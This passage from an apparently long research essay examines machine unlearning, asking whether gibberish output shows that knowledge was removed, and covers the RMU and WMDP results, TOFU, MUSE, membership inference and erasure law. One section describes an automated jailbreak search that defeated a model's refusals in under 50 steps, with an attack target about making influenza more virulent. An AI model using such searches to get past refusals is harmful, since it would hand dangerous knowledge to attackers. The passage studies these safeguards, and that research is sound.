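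Secrecy also matters less for hazardous knowledge. If a chatbot produces gibberish only when someone mentions a certain private person, a stranger might guess that the person asked for their data to be deleted. A company that removes knowledge of biological weapons has no similar secret to protect and can announce the removal.

The last reason is that someone who asks how to make a virus deadlier has no claim to a well-written reply. This is convincing for attackers, but it doesn't cover the other people who ask about viruses.

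### Losses in neighbouring subjects

MMLU includes introductory questions on virology and computer security. Li and colleagues found that RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's virology score from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and its computer security score from 65.0% to 45.0%. Scores in less closely related subjects fell less, from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology and from 50% to 49% in college computer science. The larger Yi-34B's virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%.

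Losing 26.5 points in one subject lowers the overall MMLU score by less than half a point, because the score is an average of 57 equally weighted subjects. A model can therefore lose nearly everything it knew about introductory virology and still appear to have kept its general knowledge.

Li and colleagues link the imprecision to their choice of retain set. They had collected ordinary biology papers and computing text to mark the boundary between harmless and hazardous knowledge, but RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because similar text could teach the model the removed knowledge again. So they used general encyclopedia text, which gives the method little information about where virology becomes dangerous. The same problem can arise with harmless subjects. When they used RMU to remove MMLU's two law subjects, Zephyr-7B's score in jurisprudence,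 a subject it was supposed to retain, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

These losses weaken the claim that nobody who asks deserves a good answer. A nursing student who asks how a virus enters a cell has done nothing suspicious. MMLU records only the letter of the chosen answer, so we can't tell from the virology score whether that student would get a fluent mistake or a string of repeated words. Gibberish is a real possibility, because RMU may affect text that resembles its forget set the same way it affects the forget set.

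Li and colleagues propose structured access as a remedy. The provider would serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, after checking their identities. This would help a research laboratory, but a student with a single question is unlikely to apply. Li and colleagues expect the conflict to be worse in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. In biology, they think a model could lose some material, such as the history of weapons programmes, with little effect on medicine or defence. Barez and colleagues also argue that unlearning cannot be a complete safety measure, partly because some knowledge has both good and bad uses.

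### Gibberish as evidence of removal

Li and colleagues not only accept gibberish but count it as a signal of RMU's resilience. They tested Yi-34B with an automated search for text that, when added to a prompt, overcomes a model's refusal to answer. The original model refused both test questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, but the search overcame each refusal in fewer than 50 steps. Against the unlearned model, the search still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours.

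The reasoning contrasts gibberish with refusals. A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, and an attacker who defeats the refusal gets it. If the model no longer refuses but produces only gibberish, perhaps it no longer has the knowledge. The biology example fits this reading. The attack aimed to make the reply begin "To make influenza A more virulent", and the unlearned model got as far as "To make influenza A and More more and more More" before it started looping. The model had stopped refusing but gave no information.

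The experiment was small and qualitative, with two prompts, one model and one kind of attack. A failed search also cannot prove that no successful prompt exists. Gandikota and Zhao (2024) express this doubt in the heading "Is Gibberish Really Safety?" in *AI Safety*, a university course page.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. They trained each probe to pick the correct option on half of the WMDP questions in biology or cybersecurity, then tested it on the other half. At every layer of the RMU models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does not merely mask the information.

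They are less confident in the next part of the paper, where they concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changed only three layers. The two statements are easier to reconcile if one separates a model's parameters, which store knowledge across many layers, from its activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. If the altered layers scramble a question near the start, later layers never receive it in a usable form, so probes on those layers would find little even if their parameters were unchanged. Gibberish is ambiguous in the same way, because a model could produce it whether it has lost the knowledge or only access to it.

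If users can only send prompts and read the replies, making knowledge inaccessible may be as good as removing it, provided that no prompt restores access. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for this situation, in which a company keeps the model on its own computers. The case is different when anyone can download and change the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that a growing body of research has found that this kind of unlearning does not survive later training.

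### Audits of what remains inside

Several papers from 2026 examine a model's internal representations (its activations) as well as its output. They all conclude that clean output does not prove the knowledge was removed, but their evidence about RMU is conflicting. Some of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which produce no text and so cannot produce gibberish.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested language models, including Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology. They begin with a proof that output and internal knowledge can come apart. Let *S* be a sensitive fact, *R* the activations just before the model computes its token scores, *C* the text so far and *Z* the next token. The mutual information *I* between two things measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the fact affects the model's position along one direction in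 *R*. Under certain assumptions about random variation,

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position for each possible fact, $N(\mu_S)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$ measure how widely these positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the random noise. The number ε limits how much movement in this direction can change the tokens' scores relative to one another.

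If ε is zero, moving in this direction adds the same amount to every score. Softmax cancels this, so the next token carries no information about the fact. The activations can still contain any amount of information about it, because the first bound does not depend on ε. The proof shows that a model can represent a fact without that fact affecting its output at all, but not that any particular unlearning method produces such a model.

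To test whether unlearned models still contained hazardous knowledge, Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote the WMDP biology questions without their answer options. At each layer of the models, they trained a small decoder to write the correct answer from the activations. They used 80% of the questions for training and the other 20% for testing, and a language model graded how much hazardous knowledge each reply revealed. Models unlearned with NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, or a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data revealed almost no hazardous knowledge in their normal output, but the decoders still recovered substantial hazardous content.

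With the decoders, RMU was substantially more vulnerable than SimNPO and NPO, although it had looked the most thorough on the original multiple-choice questions. It scored 31.2% on those, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that disturbing the ranking of four letters at one position is enough to make a model fail a multiple-choice test, and that the rest of an answer may survive. This would also explain why Li and colleagues found so little with linear probes, which also only had to choose among four options.

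The decoders may have contributed some of the answers themselves, because they were trained on most of the questions and questions in one test often resemble each other. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this risk by training Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU and could not have known any of these authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly. One way to rule out this effect is to run the same decoder on a model that never had the knowledge, but WMDP has no such model.

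An audit of image classifiers shows how much that comparison matters. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made networks forget one category of picture, then trained a linear probe to recognise that category from the last layer's activations. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten category in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 categories. "Random labels" means training on the forgotten pictures with arbitrary labels, and "gradient ascent" here includes ordinary training on the retained pictures.

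| Network | CIFAR-10: output | CIFAR-10: probe | CIFAR-100: output | CIFAR-100: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without the category | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |

A high probe score alone cannot show that unlearning failed and left hidden knowledge in the network. After random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10, the network never outputs the forgotten category, but the probe identifies it 92.5% of the time. The probe also scores 77.4% on a network retrained without that category, because features learned from other pictures are enough to distinguish it. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network even scores higher under the probe than the original. Comparing the unlearned network's score with the retrained network's is more informative, and for gradient ascent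 the unlearned network scores lower on both datasets.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) also studied image classifiers, using retrained networks as the baseline. They trained ten networks without one CIFAR-10 category and measured how similarly other networks represented pictures from that category. To compare two networks, they calculated the similarity between every pair of pictures within each network, then checked how well the two sets of similarities matched, with 1 as a perfect match. A further retrained network scored 0.800 on average, and the original network scored 0.580.

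Four of the unlearning methods never identified the forgotten category and kept at least 97% accuracy on the rest. Their similarity scores were 0.627, 0.603, 0.517 and 0.087. Two of the four were less similar to the retrained network than the original network had been before any unlearning. This does not mean they retained more knowledge, because a score of 0.087 may simply reflect representations that unlearning had scrambled. These methods would fail a strict version of the retraining standard but pass the suppression standard. Yong and colleagues present the comparison as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that every kind of unlearning has to pass it.

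*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) comes closest to combining a language-model audit with a proper reference. It tests Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on privacy and copyright material, though not on WMDP. The paper uses simple classifiers to predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, and defines residual knowledge as the information about the answer that they can read from both the original and the unlearned model. The maximum is one bit, because the question is yes-or-no. For Llama on TOFU, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08, compared with 0.002 for the retrained model.

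This is a much better result for RMU than the one from Reisizadeh and colleagues, but the two audits measured different things. One tested whether a model could recognise that a text belongs to the forget set, and the other whether it could write out what the text says. They also covered different material, with facts about 20 invented authors in one and a body of scientific knowledge in the other. Gradient ascent and RMU are both prone to gibberish, yet they came out at opposite ends of the scale in the results from Goel and colleagues, so an evaluator could not judge from gibberish how much information a method had left behind.

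### When tests of removal mislead

Feng and colleagues conclude that many evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive. They think these tests can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is. Three of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

A test can understate how much knowledge unlearning removed if its prompt supplies the answers. Earlier researchers used an optimised prompt of 100 tokens to get an unlearned model to answer about 55% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that encoding that many answers takes about 1,430 bits and that a prompt of this length can hold about 1,500, so the prompt might have taught the model the answers instead of revealing that it still knew them. But this calculation shows only that the prompt could have held the answers. The earlier researchers optimised it on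 fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to more than a thousand others.

Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used the copy to optimise a prompt. They gave this prompt to the ordinary model, which had neither seen the answers in this training nor gone through unlearning, and its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that prompts can carry knowledge into a model. It could also mean that the ordinary model knew more than its first score indicated and that a better prompt brought this out.

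The form of the answer can also change the conclusion. When Feng and colleagues repeated the optimised-prompt test on an unlearned model, it got 53.9% of the biology questions right when scored by letter, but only 26.3% when scored by the text of the answers. The first result suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge, while the second suggests that the attack had recovered very little.

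They then compared RMU and NPO with the original Zephyr-7B on 100 questions from each WMDP subject, searching for short additions to the prompt that would produce the right answer. When the correct letter only had to score higher than the other three, both unlearned models were slightly less successful than the original. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, they were much less successful. One would expect this pattern if the models still often ranked the right letter first among the four but scored some irrelevant token above all of them. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU still reduced success in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to increase it.

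A developer who offers a model only through a chat service has most reason to care about the written answers, since an attacker would receive these. RMU did well on them in this comparison, but a model can do well on them by producing gibberish. The multiple-choice scores matter more for the claim that the knowledge is gone, and RMU's advantage over the original model was small on those.

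## Why do privacy and copyright tests treat gibberish as failure?

Unlike WMDP, privacy and copyright tests usually have a reference model that was retrained without the content to be forgotten. This model writes fluent sentences about people and books it has never encountered. An unlearned model that answers the same questions with repeated words therefore fails to match the reference, even if it reveals nothing. Some scores in these tests don't follow this reasoning, though, and the laws that motivate the tests don't require it.

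### How a model writes about things it never learned

A language model writes almost as fluently about subjects it doesn't know. Maini and colleagues tested Llama-2 on questions about TOFU's invented authors before training it on them, and its answers already had a word-overlap score of 0.36 with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A question indicates the form of its answer and often some of the content. Training on the authors raised the score to 0.98. On the fluency measure that Zhai and colleagues used, the reference Llama-2, retrained without the authors to be forgotten, scored slightly higher than the model trained on all the authors.

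Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, put the argument in mathematical form. Take any set of possible answers to a question. Let ρ be the probability that the retrained reference gives an answer from that set, and α the highest probability that the unlearned model gives to the same set. If α is smaller than ρ, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_R, \pi) \ge \rho - \alpha$$

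where $p_R$ and π are the two models' distributions over answers. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one set of answers. It runs from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that never give the same answer. The inequality follows directly from the definition, since the largest difference must be at least as big as the difference on the chosen set.

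Let the set contain every readable answer to the question about Oda Ferrant's mother. If the retrained reference gives a readable answer 99% of the time and the unlearned model does so 5% of the time, the distance between them is at least 0.94.

Cong and colleagues mainly use the inequality to show that suppressing an answer can also be a mistake. Suppose the retain set includes an article about Ferrant's childhood on an island with a lighthouse, so the retrained reference mentions a lighthouse 30% of the time. A model that mentions one only 1% of the time is at least 0.29 away from the reference.

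### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU compares an unlearned model with the reference through the probabilities each gives to true and false answers. For each question, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the true answer and write five false ones on the same pattern. One true answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a false version substitutes "Romance". They use a paraphrase because training makes the exact original wording unusually likely. The truth ratio for a question *q* is

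$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is the paraphrased true answer, the $\hat a_i$ are the false answers, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Raising a probability to the power $1/|a|$ gives an average per token, which keeps long answers from looking less likely merely because they are long.

A model that has learned the answer has a low truth ratio. If it gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 per token and the false ones 0.15 on average, the ratio is 0.3. A model that was never trained on text about the author tends to score closer to 1, but not exactly 1 on every question, because some false answers sound more plausible than others. Maini and colleagues therefore calculate the ratio for every question in the forget set and check whether the unlearned model's ratios are distributed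 like the reference model's, instead of setting a target for each ratio.

For this they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every possible value, the test compares the share of the two models' ratios that fall below it. The largest gap between the shares is called *D*. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *D* runs from 0 to 1, and with *n* questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

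$$\text{forget quality} \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

with results above 1 counting as 1. A high value means that the test cannot tell the models apart.

The table gives an invented example with 40 questions, the same number as in TOFU's smallest task. The middle columns count the questions whose truth ratios fall in each range. The example assumes that the largest gaps occur at the boundaries between ranges.

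| Model | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 | *D* | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 8 | 14 | 12 | 6 | | |
| Forgot too little | 26 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.0006 |
| Forgot about the right amount | 11 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Forgot too much | 1 | 3 | 14 | 22 | 0.45 | 0.0006 |

The model that forgot too little has 65% of its truth ratios below 0.5, compared with 20% for the reference. The model that forgot too much has 10% below 0.8, compared with 55% for the reference. Both gaps are 45 percentage points, so the models fail equally badly. But a score that rewarded higher truth ratios without limit would rank the model that forgot too much first.

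When Maini and colleagues checked their test on real models, a model with random parameters scored about as low as one that had learned every author and forgotten none. On the smallest forget set, both had a forget quality of 0.0005. On the 400 questions about 20 authors, the random model scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and the other about 1 × 10⁻¹⁹. Pairs of retrained models, which should match, scored between 0.77 and 0.99.

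Forget quality also depends on the number of questions. A gap of 0.15 gives a score of 0.81 with 40 questions but about 0.0002 with 400, because the same gap is harder to attribute to chance in a larger sample. Scores from the 2-author and 20-author tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

### When gibberish passes the truth-ratio test

Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that outputs gibberish can score high on forget quality. Such a model may give true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities. If it gives a true answer a probability of 0.00001 per token and the false ones 0.000008, its truth ratio is 0.8. A fluent model with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20 has the same ratio, even though the gibberish model would almost never write either answer.

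This seems to contradict the failure of the model with random parameters. The likely explanation is that matching the reference on one question is much easier than matching its whole distribution. A model with random parameters probably assigns all answers about the same low probability, so its ratios would cluster around 1, while the reference's are spread out. Gradient ascent can distort the probabilities less evenly, so the ratios could fall almost anywhere. In one example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, a model that only repeats "always" has a reported truth ratio of 0.00. Under TOFU's original definition, a model that has learned the answer perfectly would get the same score. Forget quality therefore penalises gibberish only in some cases.

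Maini and colleagues use a second score, model utility, to catch what the first one misses. It combines nine measurements on retained authors, real authors and world facts using the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any one of them is. For example, eight measurements of 0.6 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. Model utility detects general collapse well, but it misses incoherence limited to the forgotten authors because none of the nine measurements uses questions about them.

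A good forget quality score also applies only to the wording and language of the test. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result depends significantly on whether evaluators use the original answers or paraphrases. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) made Llama 3 forget TOFU authors in English. The model passed in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed when they asked the same questions in Hindi's own script.

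Even a model that was never trained on the forgotten content can fail the test. The original Llama-2, which was never trained on any of the invented authors, scored 0.17 on the smallest forget set but 0.03 and 0.003 on the larger ones, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test measures how closely a model matches a reference model with a particular training history, and Llama-2 differs from that reference because it also never learned about the other invented authors or how TOFU's answers are phrased.

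### MUSE's six criteria

TOFU uses short questions about invented people. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) test unlearning on longer, real texts: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. For each dataset, they trained a reference model without the forget set, starting from a model that had seen neither the articles nor the books. The first three of their six criteria reflect what data owners might want, and the last three what the company running the model might want.

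| Criterion | Measurement | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorization | Give the model the start of a forgotten text and compare its continuation with the original | Low overlap |
| No knowledge memorization | Ask questions about forgotten texts and compare the answers with the correct ones | Low overlap |
| No privacy leakage | Check whether forgotten texts look different from texts the model never saw | Same as the reference |
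| Utility preservation | Ask questions about retained texts | High overlap with correct answers |
| Scalability | Repeat with larger forget sets, up to 3.3 million tokens of news | Little loss of utility |
| Sustainability | Unlearn four sets of news articles one after another | Little loss of utility |

Lee and colleagues include the last criterion because deletion requests arrive at different times, and a company that has about a month to act on each one cannot always wait to combine them.

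Their privacy score uses a membership inference attack, a method of guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. Models usually have a lower loss on texts they trained on. The attack, called Min-K% Prob, looks at the least likely tokens in each text. To measure its success, Lee and colleagues compare forgotten texts with a holdout set of similar texts that the model never saw. The result is a number called the AUC. As they calculate it, this is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen holdout text. Privacy leakage is then

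$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

On the news articles, the retrained reference has an AUC of 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected if the two kinds of text looked the same. The original model has an AUC of almost 0 because nearly every article it trained on looks more familiar than the holdout articles. Its privacy leakage is −99.8%, while Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%. Lower values indicate under-unlearning, and higher values indicate over-unlearning.

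NPO combined with ordinary training on retained data scored 105.8% on the news articles. Rearranging the formula gives an AUC of 0.47 × (1 + 1.058), or about 0.97. This means that in about 97 of 100 pairs, the unlearned article was less predictable to the model than one it had never been trained on. An attacker could therefore separate the two groups almost as well as before unlearning by reversing the guess. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model, where an attacker who works out that a patient's record was in the training data may learn that the patient has the disease.

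The same model still scored 54.6 out of 100 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the reference. It assigned the articles' text an extremely low probability but retained much of the information in them. Over-unlearning in this sense concerns the loss, so a model can over-unlearn without writing gibberish.

The privacy score can also fail to detect general collapse. NPO without retained data produced models that scored zero on questions about both forgotten and retained texts. Their privacy leakage was 24.4% on the news articles and −24.3% on the books, so MUSE classed the first as over-unlearning and the second as under-unlearning. Gradient ascent alone also scored zero on all the news questions, yet its leakage of 5.2% was only just outside the accepted range. A collapsed model probably assigns low probability to the holdout texts too,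 in which case the forgotten ones no longer stand out. Local incoherence should be easier to detect this way because it affects only the forgotten texts.

### Scores that reward gibberish

No value of MUSE's two memorization scores is low enough to count as excessive forgetting. Both use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The table shows the scores of the retrained references, out of 100.

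| Retrained reference | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization |
|---|---|---|
| News | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Books | 14.3 | 28.9 |

These models were never trained on the forgotten texts, so the overlap comes from common phrases and reasonable guesses, like the "schoolteacher" reply about Ferrant's mother. A model that repeats one word would usually score close to zero, which would count as better forgetting under MUSE.

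This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' own principle that an unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one on any measure. They report the retrained model's scores beside the others, but describe methods that score below it as performing "exceptionally well". Yoon and colleagues criticise this part of MUSE for treating low overlap as success without comparing the models' distributions.

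Scoring the distance from the reference would change the ranking. A method called Who's Harry Potter, which adjusts the model's predictions as it writes, scored 19.7 for verbatim memorization on the news articles, 1.1 points from the reference score of 20.8. A score of zero is much further from the reference but counts as better under the current rule. Lee and colleagues have a reason to prefer low scores here, since a publisher is unlikely to complain that a model reproduces too little of its text. But this reason supports the suppression standard, and it would apply equally well to hazardous knowledge.

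Privacy and copyright research does not consistently treat gibberish as failure. MUSE's privacy score follows the retraining standard, while its memorization scores follow the suppression standard. Papers that use TOFU are also divided. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers used TOFU's questions without its retrained reference and judged forgetting by whether the model still reproduced the old answers.

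### Legal requirements

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" in certain cases, for example when the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The article does not define erasure, mention trained models or set a standard for what a system should output afterwards, so it does not settle whether gibberish counts as failure.

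The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous in Opinion 28/2024. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant. The opinion does not require fluent answers, so gibberish could help a company meet the condition about queries, but it would not by itself satisfy the one about extraction. Regulators can order a company that has used data unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or even the whole model.

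The GDPR rule most relevant to what an answer says is the accuracy principle in Article 5, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase inaccurate data. This could favour gibberish over the retrained reference's behaviour, because a string of repeated words makes no claim about anyone. A reference that has never read about a real person may invent a job or a birthplace for them, and such an invention about an identifiable person could be inaccurate personal data.

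*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that making personal data anonymous satisfies the law, even without removing the data's influence on the model, because anonymous data falls outside the regulation. If that is right, the retraining standard is stricter than Article 17. The standard would still be useful as a scientific definition, but a company could not cite the law as the reason for using it.

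Copyright remedies don't depend on how well a model writes after the work is removed, either. The United States Copyright Act allows courts to order an infringer to stop, pay damages, and destroy infringing copies and the equipment used to make them. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts free for others to use, so MUSE's criterion of no knowledge memorization goes further than copyright requires. A model may lawfully retain facts about a novel's plot if it learned them from reviews.

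Matching a retrained model also does not guarantee privacy, which is the purpose of the GDPR's right to erasure. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of its ten employees as €50,000. One of them asks for deletion, and the firm publishes a new average of €48,000 for the other nine. This is the figure it would have published if the tenth person had never been included. Yet anyone with both averages can work out the salary totals, €500,000 and €432,000, and subtract to learn that the person earned €68,000.

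*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the problem to the definition of unlearning, because retraining determines what a model outputs, but privacy depends on what those outputs reveal. People who remain in the data can also lose privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct almost all the training data. This holds under any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies.

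### Can any method match the retrained reference?

The main objection to the retraining standard is the proof by Yu and colleagues that gradient ascent can drive models trained in different orders too far apart to match the same reference. In their simplified linear setting, if two such models' parameters differ by $\Delta_0$ before unlearning, the difference after *t* steps is

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0$$

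where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a difference unchanged, and *M* depends on the forget set and the step size.

If a model has a single parameter and its loss is its squared error, the slope of the loss is proportional to the error, so each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error by a fixed factor above 1. Any difference between the errors of two such models grows by the same factor. If the factor is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps.

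The theorem guarantees failure only after enough steps, but experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters suggest that stopping early does not avoid it. Yu and colleagues trained the models on four datasets in sequence, covering general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last, then made each model unlearn them. After one pass of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal had fallen by 14.9, 7.2, 8.2 and 2.9 respectively. Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals had come last.

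Training order also affected what the models forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of the same unsafe answers, then made it unlearn one. The other phrasing remained likely in four of six training orders, while both became unlikely in the other two. The same method could therefore leave a paraphrase intact in one model and remove it from another trained on the same data.

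In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the other three datasets in the same order throughout, so removing the refusals leaves the same training sequence in all four cases. The four models therefore share one retrained reference, and at most one of them can match it exactly. The reply that each training order has its own reference fails for this experiment.

Approximate unlearning is less demanding, however. Yu and colleagues did not train the reference, so their results do not show how far each model was from it. Yong and colleagues treat the reference as a range of models, so four unlearned models could differ and all still fall within it. This seems unlikely where the effect on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points, but only retraining several times would show whether they do.

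Another reply is that the result has limited scope, since Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during the original training, or come with formal guarantees under stronger assumptions. They conclude that a method cannot match the retrained model if it uses only the forget set and has no information about the training order. A method could also use retained data, but they warn that it may need too much.

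Cong and colleagues use this approach in a method called EASE. It trains two small helper models, one on the forget set and similar retained examples, and the other on those retained examples alone. As the main model writes, EASE subtracts the first helper's token scores and adds the second's, to remove only what the forget set contributed. The researchers prove that if the estimated correction to each answer's log-probability is within 0.1 of the true one, every answer's probability stays within about 22% of the reference's. EASE had the best combined score in five of six main TOFU settings, but this does not prove that its correction was within 0.1 of the true one.

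Yoon and colleagues also address the complaint that retraining a large commercial model is impractical. They argue that a goal can be right even if it is hard to reach, and that replacing it with an easier one hides what a developer is promising. Where full retraining is impossible, they suggest repeating only the training stage that used the forget set, running the comparison on a smaller model, or using a copy saved before the forget set was introduced. The developer should then state what the substitute can and cannot show.

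These difficulties don't make gibberish a closer match. The possible reference models may differ in detail, but they all produce coherent English. An unlearned model that guesses "schoolteacher" slightly too often may fail a strict test, but it is still much closer to any of them than a model that repeats "lamp".

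## Can incoherent output reveal what was removed?

Incoherent output can reveal what was removed if it appears on only one subject. Suppose Oda Ferrant were a real novelist who had asked a company to delete her data. A stranger asks the company's chatbot about fifty novelists. It writes fluently about 49 of them, with some mistakes, but answers the question about Ferrant with "lamp lamp lamp". A model that had never been trained on text about her would have guessed. The answer contains no facts about Ferrant, but the stranger can infer that the model was once trained on text about her and that someone wanted it removed. If the model were incoherent on every subject, its output would reveal less because it would not single anyone out.

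### The Streisand effect

An attempt to hide something can draw attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) described the same effect in unlearning. Its experiments used small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of ten celebrities. In one task, a network had to forget 100 pictures from a category and still recognise the category in other pictures.

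Golatkar and colleagues compared the entropy of the original network, a network retrained without the pictures to be forgotten, and a network that had unlearned them using random labels. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers. With ten categories, it runs from 0, when the network is certain, to about 2.3, when every category gets 10%. The original network was very confident about the pictures it had to forget, and the retrained network was less so. After unlearning with random labels, the entropy on these pictures clustered around the chance level, unlike that of the retrained network. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that such a method may reveal more about the forgotten pictures than the original network did. They based this on the shape of the distributions and did not report how often an attacker would guess correctly.

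Error rates can also reveal a deletion. The retrained networks misclassified only 15.3% of the forgotten celebrity pictures and 19.3% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures, because they still recognised most of them from similar examples. Deleting the whole category from the output layer raised the error on the same pictures to 100%, which no retrained network would produce.

### Membership inference works in both directions

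In the simplest form of membership inference, an attacker guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is unusually low. The attacker needs similar texts from outside the training data for comparison, because a plain sentence has a low loss in almost any model.

If gradient ascent goes too far, an unusually high loss marks the text as deleted just as clearly. In the invented example below, four texts that no model has seen have losses of 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6. The attacker compares each one with each of four deleted texts, which makes 16 pairs.

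| Model | Losses on the deleted texts | Pairs in which the deleted text has the higher loss | Deleted texts outside the range 2.4 to 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 2.5, 2.9, 3.1, 3.5 | 8 of 16 (0.50) | 0 |
| Under-unlearned | 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.6 | 1 of 16 (0.06) | 3 |
| Over-unlearned | 3.4, 7.5, 9.1, 12.0 | 15 of 16 (0.94) | 3 |

An attacker who looks only for low losses would miss the deleted texts in the over-unlearned model, but one who looks for unusually low or high losses would find three of the four in both models. A low loss suggests only that the model trained on a text, while a very high loss on an ordinary text also suggests that someone later removed it.

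The shares in the third column are AUC values, the quantity behind MUSE's privacy score. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, a competition for unlearning methods, used a version that penalises both directions equally:

$$\text{MIA score} = 1 - 2\,\lvert \mathrm{AUC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

The retrained model in the example scores 1, and the other two score 0.125. In the competition, the runner-up's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.944 on tests of forgetting the right documents and remembering the others, but only 0.048 on this measure. Its AUC must therefore have been about 0.02 or 0.98, so an attacker could separate the deleted biographies from unseen ones almost perfectly. The winner scored 0.847 on this measure, which means an AUC of about 0.42 or 0.58.

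Ramakrishna and colleagues took the runner-up's low score as a sign that some of the information was still in the model, but over-unlearning would produce the same score. The runner-up's paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), warns that membership inference and word-overlap scores are not enough to establish successful unlearning.

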